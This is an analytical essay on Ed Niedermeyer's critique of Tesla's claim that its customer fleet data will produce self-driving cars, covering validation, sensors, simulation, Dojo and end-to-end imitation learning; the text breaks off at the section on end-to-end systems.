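# Ed Niedermeyer's critique of Tesla's claim that fleet data will deliver self-driving cars

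## Tesla's case for a lead built on fleet data

Elon Musk, chief executive of the American electric carmaker Tesla, has argued since 2015 that the company's software will learn to drive on its own from fleet data. This data consists of the video, sensor readings and driver actions that Tesla collects from customers' cars. Tesla has far more connected cars on the road than any competitor, so Musk argues that it can improve faster.

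Ed Niedermeyer disputes Tesla's claim that fleet data will deliver self-driving cars. He is a journalist who wrote *Ludicrous: The Unvarnished Story of Tesla Motors* (2019) and co-hosts the Autonocast, a podcast about automated vehicles. He is responding to a fairly specific engineering argument, which Tesla set out most fully at its Autonomy Day investor event in April 2019.

### Neural networks, automation levels and the long tail

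Tesla's driving software, which it calls Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from examples instead of written rules. To train a network to recognise bicycles, an engineer supplies thousands of images labelled with the right answers, rather than describing a bicycle in code. Each time the network gives a wrong answer, a training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside it to shrink the error. After enough rounds, the network can usually recognise bicycles in new images, as long as they look something like the ones in the training images. The result depends heavily on the examples, and the University of Michigan Library's *Under the Hood*, a primer on Autonomy Day, treats labelled training data as a key part of Tesla's argument that it will win.

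The standards body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise it constantly. A Level 4 system needs no human within its operating domain, which is the set of places and conditions its designers built it for, such as certain districts of one city when there is no snow. A Level 5 system needs no human anywhere a person could drive. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, operates at Level 4. The FSD that Tesla sells to customers is Level 2.

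Waymo's cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla's customer cars rely on cameras instead. A camera produces a flat image, so the software has to infer how far away things are, which makes Tesla more dependent on its neural networks and the examples used to train them.

Most driving is repetitive, and a few weeks of it would supply plenty of examples of lane markings and brake lights. The hard part is the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety, such as a mattress sliding off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Nobody can list them all beforehand, and a small test fleet may drive for years without encountering a particular one.

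### From one car learning to Autonomy Day

In October 2015 Tesla switched on Autopilot, its first hands-free steering feature, and a reporter asked Musk what set it apart from other carmakers' systems. "When one car learns something, they all learn it," Musk answered, according to Fehrenbacher's *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (2015). He added that each driver becomes an "expert trainer" for the system. The learning took place at Tesla, which used data the cars sent wirelessly to train its algorithms, then tested them and put them into a later software update. Fehrenbacher also describes Tesla using the fleet to draw high-precision road maps, about 100 times as detailed as ordinary navigation maps. By 2019 Musk had turned against such maps and wanted the fleet to supply examples for training neural networks instead.

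In July 2016, Tesla estimated in its master plan that worldwide regulatory approval would require around 6 billion miles of driving, and put its fleet's "learning" at just over 3 million miles a day, according to Dennin's timeline in *Tesla Autonomy Day*. At that pace, reaching the total would have taken about five and a half years, or less as Tesla sold more cars. That October, Musk announced that every new Tesla would ship with enough cameras for full self-driving. From then on, each car a customer bought added to the fleet collecting data for Tesla.

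Some on Wall Street adopted the idea. BloombergNEF, a research group that covers energy and transport, quoted Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley telling clients that Tesla was "in a very unique position" in machine learning for personal transport. By January 2019, supporters were also pointing to fleet size. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Miles Soaring* (2019) compared Tesla's fleet of hundreds of thousands of cars, growing by about 90,000 a quarter, with Waymo's very small one, which drove only in limited areas.

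Musk made the same case to investors at Autonomy Day, on 22 April 2019. According to CleanTechnica's running record of the event, *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Musk said that Tesla's big advantage was its fleet and that nobody else had one. Musk likened this to the advantage Google's search engine gets from its number of users. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand", expensive hardware that becomes worthless once software can interpret camera images well enough. Musk also dismissed systems that work only inside a mapped area, saying, "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving." So Musk was claiming both that Tesla had a head start and that its rivals had picked an approach that would never get them to the goal.

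### The data cycle that Karpathy presented

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on neural networks, made the technical argument. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), he explained how the networks work and how Tesla labels its data, then discussed the limits of simulation and the errors Tesla could find and correct using real driving. A simulator contains only what its makers thought to include, which limits its use when the problem is situations nobody anticipated.

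Karpathy described a loop. Engineers find a case that the network handles badly and send the fleet a trigger, a small piece of software that detects that case and uploads a short clip of it. Tesla labels the clips, adds them to the training set and retrains the network. It then sends the new version to customers' cars in shadow mode, where the network runs without controlling the car while Tesla compares its output with what the driver did. Tesla uses the mistakes it finds as new training examples. Once the network performs well enough, Tesla lets it affect the driving, and the engineers move on to the next weakness.

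Karpathy's best example was the cut-in, when a car in the next lane moves in front of the Tesla. Human drivers often anticipate this. A programmer could write rules to predict it, such as watching for a blinker or measuring the drift towards the line, but drivers forget to signal and the number of rules would keep growing. Tesla instead collected clips from its fleet in which a car from a neighbouring lane had moved into the Tesla's lane.

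Labelling these clips takes almost no human work. Each clip continues past the cut-in, so software can rewind it by a second or so and label the other car as about to move over. After training on many such clips, the network learned to use the blinker, the drift and the slight change in the car's angle as cues, though no one had specified them. Tesla then ran the predictor in shadow mode and collected clips of cut-ins that it predicted but that never came, and of cut-ins that it missed. Tesla added those clips to the training data and, after several rounds, let the predictions influence how the car drove.

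Drivers can also supply labels by steering. Musk described a network that predicted where a road went beyond a bend, out of the cameras' sight, by learning from the routes people took around similar bends. A company with a few hundred test cars can use this method too, but it gets far fewer free labels.

Cut-ins are a convenient case, though, because they happen on most highway trips and it is always clear within seconds whether the other car changed lanes. They are good evidence that the loop works for common events of that sort, but weaker evidence that it works for rare ones. Karpathy also gave a less common example, a bicycle strapped to the back of a car, which the network detected as two separate road users. Engineers could collect enough similar images from the fleet to correct the mistake, but only after somebody at Tesla had noticed that bicycles on cars were a problem.

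Tesla deliberately discarded nearly everything its customers' cameras recorded. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, reporting on a talk Karpathy gave in 2021, describes a dataset that held one million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects after seven rounds of shadow mode. That is about 2,800 hours of footage, which a million cars on the road would record in ten seconds. In another talk, transcribed in *post Tesla Karpathy Pytorch*, Karpathy said that Tesla collects and labels all of its data itself and trains on its own computers.

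Tesla has since rebuilt FSD around an end-to-end network, one learned system that turns sensor input directly into driving commands or a planned path. Tesla still makes the claim about data. On a recruiting page, *AI & Robotics*, it describes curating "the largest embodied AI dataset in the world" ("embodied" means AI that controls a physical machine) from the millions of cars in its fleet.

### What Musk predicted

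At Autonomy Day, Musk set out three steps to self-driving and gave a date for each. He expected the software to be "feature complete" by the end of 2019, meaning that it could perform every part of a drive, though perhaps not reliably enough to go unsupervised. By around the second quarter of 2020, he expected Tesla to consider it good enough that the person in the car would not need to pay attention. The last step was to convince regulators, and he expected the first approvals towards the end of 2020.

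Musk expected robotaxis, ride-hailing cars meant to operate without a human driver, in the same year. Dennin quotes his forecast that "for sure" there would be "over a million robo taxis on the road" in 2020. Customers would own most of them and could add their cars to a Tesla ride-hailing network or withdraw them at will. Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*, reports an estimate of $30,000 in gross profit per car per year, of which Tesla would keep 30 percent. According to The Verge's report of the event, *Tesla elon musk autonomy day investor comments self driving cars predictions*, the cars would operate at Level 5 with no geofence, or boundary on where they could go.

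These dates make sense only if one accepts the data claim. Musk said that every Tesla then in production already had the necessary hardware and lacked only the software. "The fleet wakes up with an over-the-air update," he said, according to CleanTechnica. His forecast of about a year therefore depended on how quickly fleet data would make the software reliable. Musk had missed earlier forecasts of this kind. In June 2015 he promised full self-driving within three years, and in October 2016 he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Asked about this record at the event, he conceded, "Sometimes I'm not on time," but insisted that Tesla gets things done in the end.

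### The mileage argument

Tesla could be years late and still be first, so a failed forecast does not refute its claim to a lead. The best argument for the lead is the fleet's mileage. A million cars that each drive 1,000 miles a month cover a billion miles a month. Waymo at the time was driving about a million miles a month. If a situation comes up once in every ten million miles, the Tesla fleet meets it about 100 times a month, and Waymo's cars meet it about once in ten months.

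Cumulative totals also favor Tesla. In the May 2020 Daily Kos post *The race for Robotaxis is won but not over*, a Tesla supporter credited Tesla with over three billion miles of data and Waymo with twenty million. Suppose that a situation occurs on average once every *m* miles, independently of when it last occurred. A fleet that drives *N* miles should then meet it *N*/*m* times on average, and the chance that it never meets it is about e^(−*N*/*m*). For a situation that arises once in 100 million miles, twenty million miles give an expected 0.2 encounters and an 82 percent chance of none. Three billion miles give about 30 encounters. A company cannot learn from an example it does not have, unless it can invent a realistic one. The blogger concluded that it hardly mattered whether the task needed 20 billion miles or 50 billion, because Tesla would reach either total first.

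Supporters who follow the engineering value the fleet's mileage because it gives engineers a very large pool to search for useful examples, not because they think a billion ordinary miles teach a network much. A viewer's notes in *Tesla Live Stream*, a Hacker News thread that kiddz started, summarize Karpathy's reasoning that training needs the right kind of data rather than massive amounts of the same kind. With a trigger, an engineer can collect several thousand examples of something that most drivers see once in their lives.

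Waymo accepts much of this. According to a summary by Scale, a data-labelling company, Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's leaders, said that more data about average driving has limited value, while more data about rare situations can drastically change how a model performs. Waymo has also invested in searching its records for unusual cases. The two companies disagree about how much it helps to have more driving data to search. That depends partly on the triggers, which have to recognise a situation, at least roughly, before the car can upload it. Shadow mode catches some of what the triggers miss, but only where the driver's reaction differs from the software's.

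### Tesla's latest figures

The fleet has grown about as supporters hoped. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists 9.7 million cumulative deliveries at the end of June, and Tesla (2026) reported another 486,532 for the third quarter, for a total of about 10.2 million by the end of September. That total includes scrapped cars and early ones without the cameras that FSD needs. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on Tesla's results, puts active FSD subscriptions at 1.74 million at the end of the third quarter. Tesla counts outright purchases as subscriptions.

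The count of miles driven on FSD on Tesla's safety page passed 10 billion on 4 May 2026. Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant* gives the count as 10,010,684,206, about 3.76 billion of them on city streets. By late April, customers were adding about 29 million miles a day, up from 14 million at the start of the year, according to *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina's car section (新浪汽车). That daily figure exceeds the twenty million miles Waymo had driven in total by early 2020.

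Tesla's most recent total, from November 2026, is more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) of "assisted driving", according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). This figure is a little less certain because the Chinese term may cover more than FSD. If it means FSD alone, customers have averaged about 38 million miles a day since May, which is high but plausible given the growth in subscriptions.

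Nearly all of these FSD miles were driven with a human supervising. Tesla's robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles by 2 December 2026, as Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. FSD miles also don't measure fleet data directly, because Tesla can collect clips from cars whose owners drive by hand, and it uploads only a small fraction of what any car records.

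## Niedermeyer's case against the data lead

Niedermeyer (2019), in *Tesla’s Autonomy Day Presentation Leaves Biggest Questions Unanswered*, replied to Tesla on the day of the event. He was then a senior editor at the American car website The Drive. He accepted that Tesla would have a great deal of data but thought it was poorly suited to the hardest part of developing self-driving cars, showing that they are safe.

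Niedermeyer set out his objections to the data claim in the 2019 article, which is milder than the interviews in which he later developed them. Musk had called Tesla's new processor "objectively the best chip in the world". It performed 144 trillion operations per second on less than 100 watts, more than twice as many per watt as a rival Nvidia system, which performed 320 trillion on 500 watts. Niedermeyer granted that it might be among the best in the world for its power use and price, though this would matter only if the processor was Tesla's sole hardware bottleneck. He also called a number of the people working on FSD well respected, and said this made it hard to dismiss the project as "pure fantasy". Niedermeyer (2021), in *Der Ludicrous-Modus*, the German edition of *Ludicrous*, likewise credits Tesla's success to highly capable staff doing brilliant work under very hard conditions.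 That book is mainly about Tesla as a carmaker, and one of its seventeen chapters is about Autopilot.

Niedermeyer expects self-driving cars to be among the most important technologies of the century, and he does not oppose them as such. According to his Simon & Schuster author page, he is programme director of the Ride AI Summit, a conference for leaders of the self-driving industry.

### Validation and annotation

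Niedermeyer began by distinguishing building a driving system from validating it, which means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. "Creating basic functionality is the relatively easy part," he wrote. An hour of driving can show that a car follows lanes, stops at lights and turns corners, but a year of driving one car will probably not reveal a fatal mistake that it makes once in a million miles. He thought it took millions of miles to gain even basic confidence in a single version of the software. Musk had left at most six months between "feature complete" software and cars that needed no supervision, and Niedermeyer warned that Tesla "could be wildly underestimating" the work.

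Tesla's customers can drive millions of miles, a lot for a test fleet, in a single day. Templeton (2019), who writes about self-driving cars, counted 400,000 customer cars carrying Tesla's chosen sensors in *Tesla's simulator is not that important to them, they say*. At 1,000 miles a month each, they would cover about 13 million miles a day. But he added that the fleet tests new software "mainly in an instantaneous way". In shadow mode the human is driving, so Tesla can quickly learn how often its software disagrees with people, but not what would have happened if the software had been in control. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver stayed put, for example, the recording cannot show how the lane change would have gone, because the surrounding traffic was reacting to the driver.

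Niedermeyer also objected that Tesla's customers, unlike professional testers, don't identify and annotate the difficult situations they meet, so Tesla has to search through a mass of data to find them. A trained tester can report, for example, that the car braked because it seemed to mistake a plastic bag for an animal. In a January 2022 Current Affairs interview, *Exposing the Fraudulence of Elon Musk and Tesla*, he said that testers at other companies train for weeks or months in classrooms and simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. Tesla chose its early FSD testers by scoring their ordinary driving, which in his view is a poor measure of whether someone can supervise unfinished software.

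Tesla's triggers and automatic labels address much of this objection. Drivers also mark possible errors whenever they take over from the software. Tesla can see when and where a driver took over, but not why. The driver may have seen a cyclist that the software missed, or may have wanted to stop for coffee.

The objection still holds for errors that the driver doesn't notice and that nobody at Tesla has thought to look for. Niedermeyer expected customers to become complacent, and he told Current Affairs that Google had seen this in 2012 when it tested its own supervised system, also called AutoPilot. People put on makeup, ate and used their laptops, and Google decided not to sell the system. He raised this as a danger to people on the road, but it would also damage the data. A driver looking at a phone doesn't correct the car, so if a mistake does no harm, there is no takeover for Tesla to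 find.

### What the sensors record

In 2019, Tesla's and Waymo's cars both had cameras on all sides, but a Tesla had only one radar, facing forward, while Waymo's cars had four radars and separate lidar units for short, medium and long range. Niedermeyer thought this difference mattered for learning as well as for driving. He wrote that without several kinds of sensor covering every direction, Tesla's recordings of a difficult moment might be too incomplete to identify the error or to train the network to avoid it.

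Niedermeyer's point about sensors bears most directly on the data lead, because more miles can't restore information that the sensors never captured. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in May 2016 and March 2019, in which Tesla's vision system failed to detect the side of a white trailer against a bright sky. When the trailer and the sky are nearly the same shade, the video contains little information that distinguishes them. Lidar measures the distance to an object whatever its colour. But a person reviewing such a clip can often make out the trailer, and then the clip is a good training example. The objection applies only when the recording is too poor for a person to make out the object.

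Tesla replied that cameras can measure distance well enough. Karpathy described a network that learns to estimate distance from ordinary video without human labels, and so produces something like the cloud of 3D points that lidar gives. The method uses the fact that an object seen from two positions shifts between the two images, and a nearer object shifts more. The two images can come from two cameras, or from one camera at two moments while the car is moving. If the positions are a distance *b* apart and the object is at distance *z*, the shift is proportional to *b*/*z*. A small error in measuring the shift produces an error in distance that grows roughly as *z*², so a method that is off by 1 metre at 50 metres is off by about 16 metres at 200. A network can do better by using other clues, such as the usual size of a car.

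Miller reports Tesla's estimate that its cars can detect other vehicles about 250 metres ahead, and he agrees that the camera-based approach works well in ideal conditions. He worries more about glare, darkness and objects that appear suddenly. When a car comes over a hill towards a stopped vehicle, lidar measures the distance at once, while a camera system needs more time to estimate it.

Musk and Karpathy also argued that people drive using only their eyes. Niedermeyer accepted that Tesla could build the basic functions with vision alone, but said that additional sensors become more important as validation reaches harder situations. Tesla could catch frequent errors in its distance estimates by driving a few test cars that carry both cameras and lidar. For rare situations, however, it would then depend on a small test fleet, as its rivals do.

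Since 2019 Tesla has moved further in the direction that worried Niedermeyer, removing the forward radar from its cars during 2021 and 2022. Miller reports that a high-resolution radar quietly returned in late 2023, but he also describes Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, as having eight cameras and no radar, so Tesla's cars in general probably don't use radar again.

### Hidden errors and simulated variations

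Engineers can't easily tell which features of an image a neural network relies on. Niedermeyer feared that Tesla's network would learn something false from an incomplete picture of the world and that nobody would notice until validation. He thought Tesla might then have to "roll back its progress" and retrain. Suppose that nearly every stopped truck in the training clips has its hazard lights on. The network might come to rely on the lights, do well in most tests, and then fail to recognise a truck with its lights off.

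Tesla routinely retrains its network, on every turn of Karpathy's loop. If the fleet can supply several thousand clips of unlit trucks, the correction may be quick. Validation is slower because a retrained network may have lost an ability that the old one had, so evidence about the old version only partly applies to the new one. Niedermeyer's remedy, more precise sensor data, is less convincing. Better sensors would prevent some false lessons, but a network trained on lidar can also learn misleading shortcuts.

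Niedermeyer made a better point about simulation. Musk and Karpathy had said that simulators can't provide the kind of data found on real roads. He answered that Waymo, Nvidia and others take scenes from real driving and replay them in simulation with many variations. If a test car records one dangerous cut-in, engineers can change the other car's speed, the gap, the angle and the moment it starts to move over. Ten values for each would give 10,000 versions. The software under test controls the simulated car in each version, so engineers can see the results of its decisions, which they can't do in shadow mode.

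Simulation shrinks Tesla's mileage advantage, because a company whose fleet encounters a rare event once in ten months can still train its software on thousands of versions of it. But someone has to encounter the event or think of it first. Ten thousand variations on one driver's cut-in may also be less useful than a hundred real cut-ins by different drivers, and the simulated traffic has to react as real traffic would.

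Tesla can use both methods. In 2019 it had a simulator but described it as not very important, which explains the title of Templeton's post. By AI Day in August 2021, Tesla was presenting simulation as a regular source of training examples for situations that are rare or hard to label. Tesla has therefore adopted the practice Niedermeyer described, although its fleet still gives it more real scenes to start from.

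### Driving as "probabilistic inference"

Niedermeyer gave a more general version of his argument in a 2022 interview on *Episode 88* of The War on Cars, a podcast about cities and cars. He prefers the term "probabilistic inference" to "AI" because it describes what the software does, which is "using statistics to make informed guesses about the world around you". He said that someone who lives in a fishbowl can fairly easily collect the data for accurate guesses, because that world is small. Level 4 companies improve their guesses by keeping to a small operating domain and using better sensors. Tesla was trying to guess about everywhere a person could drive, using only cameras.

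Two years later, in Better Offline's *Enron Musk Ft. Ed Niedermeyer* (2024), he compared Waymo's method to turning driving into a board game. Computers beat people at chess and Go because the rules limit how complicated the game can get, and because everyone knows where each piece is. Waymo limits the complexity by staying within one city, and gets closer to full information with lidar and radar.

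The comparison is a little too favorable to Waymo. Lidar can't measure what is behind a parked van or whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, and San Francisco has many rare situations of its own. One of Templeton's readers had already used chess to argue the opposite. The reader compared a Waymo car to a chess program that works only if its opponent plays an opening from a very small database, and bet instead on a program that can play any game but occasionally asks a human for help. Musk similarly complained that a car that depends on detailed maps fails when the road changes. That is a fair criticism of a car that follows its map regardless of what its sensors detect, but a car with good sensors can detect the mismatch and slow down. According to Miller, Tesla's cars have since adopted some onboard mapping.

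Simple probability supports Niedermeyer's preference for several kinds of sensor. If cameras and lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. In practice the misses are not fully independent, because rain, snow and fog impair cameras and lidar at the same time. This makes the gain smaller and is a good reason to carry radar as well. More fleet data can lower the cameras' miss rate, but it can't add detail to an image that glare has washed out.

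Niedermeyer told Current Affairs that developers who keep to a limited domain "can get to that 99.999%" reliability. The figure's meaning depends on what it counts. If a car makes *k* safety-critical judgements per mile and gets each one wrong with probability *p*, it drives 1/(*kp*) miles between errors on average. At 99.999%, *p* is 0.00001, so a car would average 100,000 miles between errors if it made one judgement a mile, and 10,000 if it made ten. On Better Offline he said 99.9999%, which at one judgement a mile means a million miles between errors.

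Most errors don't cause a crash, because the software may correct itself a moment later or another driver may brake. According to Miller, Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one major collision about every 505,000 miles. A car that made an error every 100,000 miles would roughly match that if one error in five led to a major collision. So 99.999% could describe a car that is safer than a human driver or far more dangerous. Niedermeyer's figure gives an idea of how rare errors have to be, but nobody could test Tesla or Waymo against it.

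### The business of selling cars

Niedermeyer thinks Tesla took this route for commercial reasons. On The War on Cars, he said Musk can't change the fact that "he wants to sell cars to people". He called Tesla's approach a textbook case of "the innovator's dilemma", the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for how successful companies mishandle a new technology because they are protecting their existing business. Tesla was already selling cars to private owners. Expensive sensors would have priced many of them out, Niedermeyer wrote, so Tesla made do with a minimal set. Private owners also expect to drive wherever they like, so Tesla had to promise Level 5, and it had to promise that it would come soon to give people a reason to buy now.

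A robotaxi company has more freedom because it can spread the cost of each car over many paid rides, service the cars centrally and stay in areas it knows. Niedermeyer said on Better Offline that someone might pay $300,000 for a car that drives itself, but not if it works only in San Francisco.

This is a plausible account of Tesla's choices, but a choice made to save money can still be right. Selling cars also gave Tesla its fleet. As Templeton pointed out, customers pay for the cars and do the driving. Tesla accepted less information in each recording in return for far more recordings, and whether that was a good trade doesn't depend on its motives. Niedermeyer also asked on Better Offline why no other company was selling Level 5 cars if they were possible. The absence of such cars is weak evidence against Tesla's claim, because Tesla says its fleet makes them possible, and no other company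 had that fleet.

Cheaper lidar has weakened the commercial arguments on both sides. According to Miller, a Waymo car in 2019 may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Early automotive lidars cost more than $75,000 in 2007, but by 2020 the same manufacturer had models of a different design for around $500 in volume. Miller cites projections that a full set of sensors with several lidars might add only $2,000 to $3,000 by 2030. If so, Musk can no longer rule out lidar on price, nor can Niedermeyer argue that it is too expensive for cars sold to private owners. Still, even a few thousand dollars per car adds up for a company that equips every car it builds. Templeton estimated in 2019 that Waymo's lidars cost $3,000 per car, and at that price Tesla would have spent about $31 billion on the 10.2 million cars it has delivered.

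By 2022 Niedermeyer was also accusing Tesla of fraud, telling Current Affairs that with FSD the company "crosses into unambiguous fraud". Part of his evidence was a 2016 promotional video. He said that Tesla had mapped the route beforehand and had driven about 500 miles to get the footage, with the system disengaging every 3.3 miles. If he is right, Tesla misled buyers about what its software could do in 2016, but that does not settle whether later software could learn to drive from fleet data. He has not softened his position since. Left Anchor's *Elon Take the Wheel*, a podcast episode about his December 2026 book of the same name, sums up its view of Musk's approach as "fundamentally dishonest, impossible, and highly dangerous from the start".

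Niedermeyer wrote in 2019 that Tesla couldn't limit its robotaxis to a set area as its rivals did, because private customers would own them. Tesla got around this by running the cars itself. In June 2025 it launched a pilot in Austin, using Model Y cars with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, within an area that Miller puts at about 245 square miles. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that by October 2026 the American road safety regulator was counting about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. Although Musk had said that a car that needs a geofence isn't really self-driving, Tesla has in practice accepted Niedermeyer's point that a smaller operating domain makes the problem easier. Customers' cars aren't confined to a set area, and they still need a supervising driver. In America, Tesla calls their software Full Self-Driving (Supervised),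 according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. In Europe, Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving.

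## Whether more computing power and end-to-end learning answer the critique

Niedermeyer made his main objections in April 2019, when Tesla's engineers still wrote much of FSD's behaviour by hand. Tesla has since bought far more computing power and replaced most of that code with an end-to-end network, so a supporter could fairly reply that he was criticising a different system.

Computing power matters to Tesla's claim about fleet data because video clips are no use until Tesla trains a network on them. The computing required is roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of video, so training a network ten times as large on ten times as much video takes about a hundred times the computing. If Tesla can't supply that much computing power, extra clips are of little use.

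### Dojo and the Nvidia clusters

Dojo was a supercomputer that Tesla designed around its own D1 chip to train networks on fleet video faster or more cheaply than it could with chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. According to AIwire's *With ‘Dojo’ in the Future, Tesla Reveals Its Massive Precursor Supercomputer* (2021), Tesla first mentioned Dojo in 2019, and in 2020 Musk promised a "truly useful exaflop", or a billion billion calculations per second. In June 2021 Tesla showed a precursor to Dojo, a cluster of Nvidia chips that it thought might be the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world. Tesla kept using Nvidia clusters throughout Dojo's history, so the company's total computing power is a poor measure of how well Dojo worked.

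Tesla presented Dojo's design at its AI Day in August 2021 and claimed to have developed the fastest AI training machine in the world, Electrek reported. Dojo joined 25 D1 chips into a single unit so that data could move between them quickly, but the unit had only 11 gigabytes of a fast but bulky memory called SRAM. The chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive, But There Are Some Major Technical Issues*, warned that researchers would have to adjust their networks heavily to fit. It also doubted the economics, because Tesla had committed to deploying only 3,000 chips, far too few to spread the development costs over, while Nvidia spreads its costs over many customers.

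Dojo went into production in July 2023. In its earnings report that month, quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla Starts Production of Dojo Supercomputer To Train Driverless Cars*, Tesla promised "faster and cheaper neural net training". Byrne, in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, reported that Tesla planned to have 13 exaflops running by the end of 2023 and 100 by the end of 2024. The 2024 target equals more than 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Tesla expected to spend over $1 billion on hardware and research. But Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a ‘Dojo’*, reported the same month that Tesla would not have needed Dojo if Nvidia could have supplied enough chips.

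Ganesh Venkataramanan, who had led Dojo for five years, left in November 2023 (Ludlow and Gurman, 2023, *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value*). Two months later Musk called Dojo "a long shot". In August 2025, Bloomberg News' *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* reported that Musk had ordered Tesla to shut the project down. About 20 Dojo staff had already gone to DensityAI, which Venkataramanan had co-founded, and Tesla planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD. Musk confirmed the change, saying it made no sense for Tesla to develop two quite different chip designs. Tesla booked $400 million of restructuring and similar charges in the second half of 2025, which probably include some of the cost of ending Dojo.

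Musk revived the Dojo name in January 2026. He said that a new chip, Dojo 3, would be for "space-based AI compute", according to TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown*. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gave investors a more ordinary purpose, lowering the cost of training. But on an earnings call that spring, transcribed by Equibles, Tesla said it had only "begun to discuss ideas for Dojo 3". In November, Tesla released a roadmap that replaces the SRAM-heavy design with several smaller chips that use stacked memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding in 'Super Intelligence'*. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) notes that the roadmap gives no computing power or schedule. Tesla is also still losing chip engineers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla loses another top chip engineer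 to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI*, reports that a senior director of AI hardware design moved to DensityAI in July.

Tesla trains its networks on two clusters of Nvidia chips in Texas, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2. In April 2026 it put their capacity at more than 100,000 and 130,000 H100 equivalents, with the second still starting up, and by July it listed both as in production. Their combined capacity is about nine times what Dojo was meant to provide by the end of 2024. Dojo's failure therefore does little to weaken the claim about fleet data, since Tesla got the computing power anyway. But it does mean that Tesla has no special advantage in training costs, because any well-funded rival can buy Nvidia chips, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, designs its own chips.

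The computer in the car sets a tighter limit. A network has to interpret the video and choose a path many times a second on whatever processor the customer bought. The processor that Musk praised at Autonomy Day, which Tesla now calls AI3, can't run the full version 14 of FSD. In 2026 Tesla began sending cars with that processor "v14 lite", which compresses the newer software's driving behaviour to fit the older processor and cameras. Musk had said in 2019 that every Tesla then in production had the necessary hardware. Niedermeyer was right to doubt that a good processor settled the hardware question, although in 2019 he was more worried about the sensors.

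### Version 12 and learning by imitation

In earlier versions of FSD, neural networks turned the camera images into a description of the scene, including lanes, cars and pedestrians, and mostly hand-written code decided how to drive through it. Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, used a single end-to-end network for city streets. Tesla said in its release notes that it had trained the network on millions of video clips and that the network replaced over 300,000 lines of code.

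This kind of training is called imitation learning. The network receives a clip up to a certain moment and learns to predict what the driver did next. If a driver moves slightly left to pass a cyclist, the clip teaches the network to notice the cyclist and how much room to leave, without an engineer having to write a rule for either.

A network trained to imitate drivers also learns their bad habits. Many people roll through a stop sign at walking pace when the road looks clear. If 80 percent of the drivers in the clips roll through at 3 mph and the rest stop completely, a network that minimises its average squared error will predict 2.4 mph, a speed none of them drove. A network that learns probabilities instead will roll through four times out of five. Neither network is trained to obey the law, because the training only rewards matching the drivers.

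Tesla's earlier problem with stop signs had a different cause. In early 2022 it recalled cars whose FSD software it had programmed to run stop signs at low speed, according to Fortune (2023). About 60,000 cars had the software at the time. Tesla's engineers had chosen that behaviour and could remove it by changing the code. To correct behaviour that a network has learned, they have to change its training examples, for instance by keeping only clips in which the driver stopped. Even then, if people mostly stop completely when a pedestrian or a police car is nearby, the network may learn to stop only in those situations.

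Small mistakes can also build up. Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, and the network gets each one wrong with a small probability *ε* as long as the situation resembles its training clips. A mistake may take the car somewhere the clips never showed, such as too close to the kerb, and in the worst case the network then gets every later decision wrong too. An error at the start leads to about *T* bad decisions and an error halfway through leads to about *T*/2, so the expected number is about *εT*²/2. If *ε* is one in 100,000 and *T* is 1,000, the average is 5 bad decisions per drive, compared with 0.01 if the car always recovered at once. Only about one drive in a hundred would go wrong, but those drives would average about 500 bad decisions each.

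Ordinary driving contains few examples of recovery, because competent drivers seldom drift towards the kerb. Customers using FSD provide them when they take over, because Tesla can record how they get the car out of a position the software put it in. I think this is a better argument for Tesla's fleet than its raw mileage, though it depends on drivers paying attention.

Tesla no longer relies on imitation alone. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the network practises driving, normally in simulation, and the training strengthens choices that earn a high score. A score that penalises rolling stops can teach the car to stop fully, even if Tesla's customers don't. Tesla reported that it improved this stage of training for version 14.3, launched in April 2026, to handle rare cases better. But engineers must decide what the score rewards, so some of the judgement that used to go into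 hand-written rules now goes into the scoring.

### The dispute over end-to-end systems

The main technical argument for an end-to-end network is that a system built in stages discards information. A perception stage might report a pedestrian standing 12 metres ahead but leave out that she is looking at her phone and leaning towards the road, so the planning code can't take those details into account. In an end-to-end network, any detail in the video can affect the driving, and training can improve every part of the system for the same purpose.

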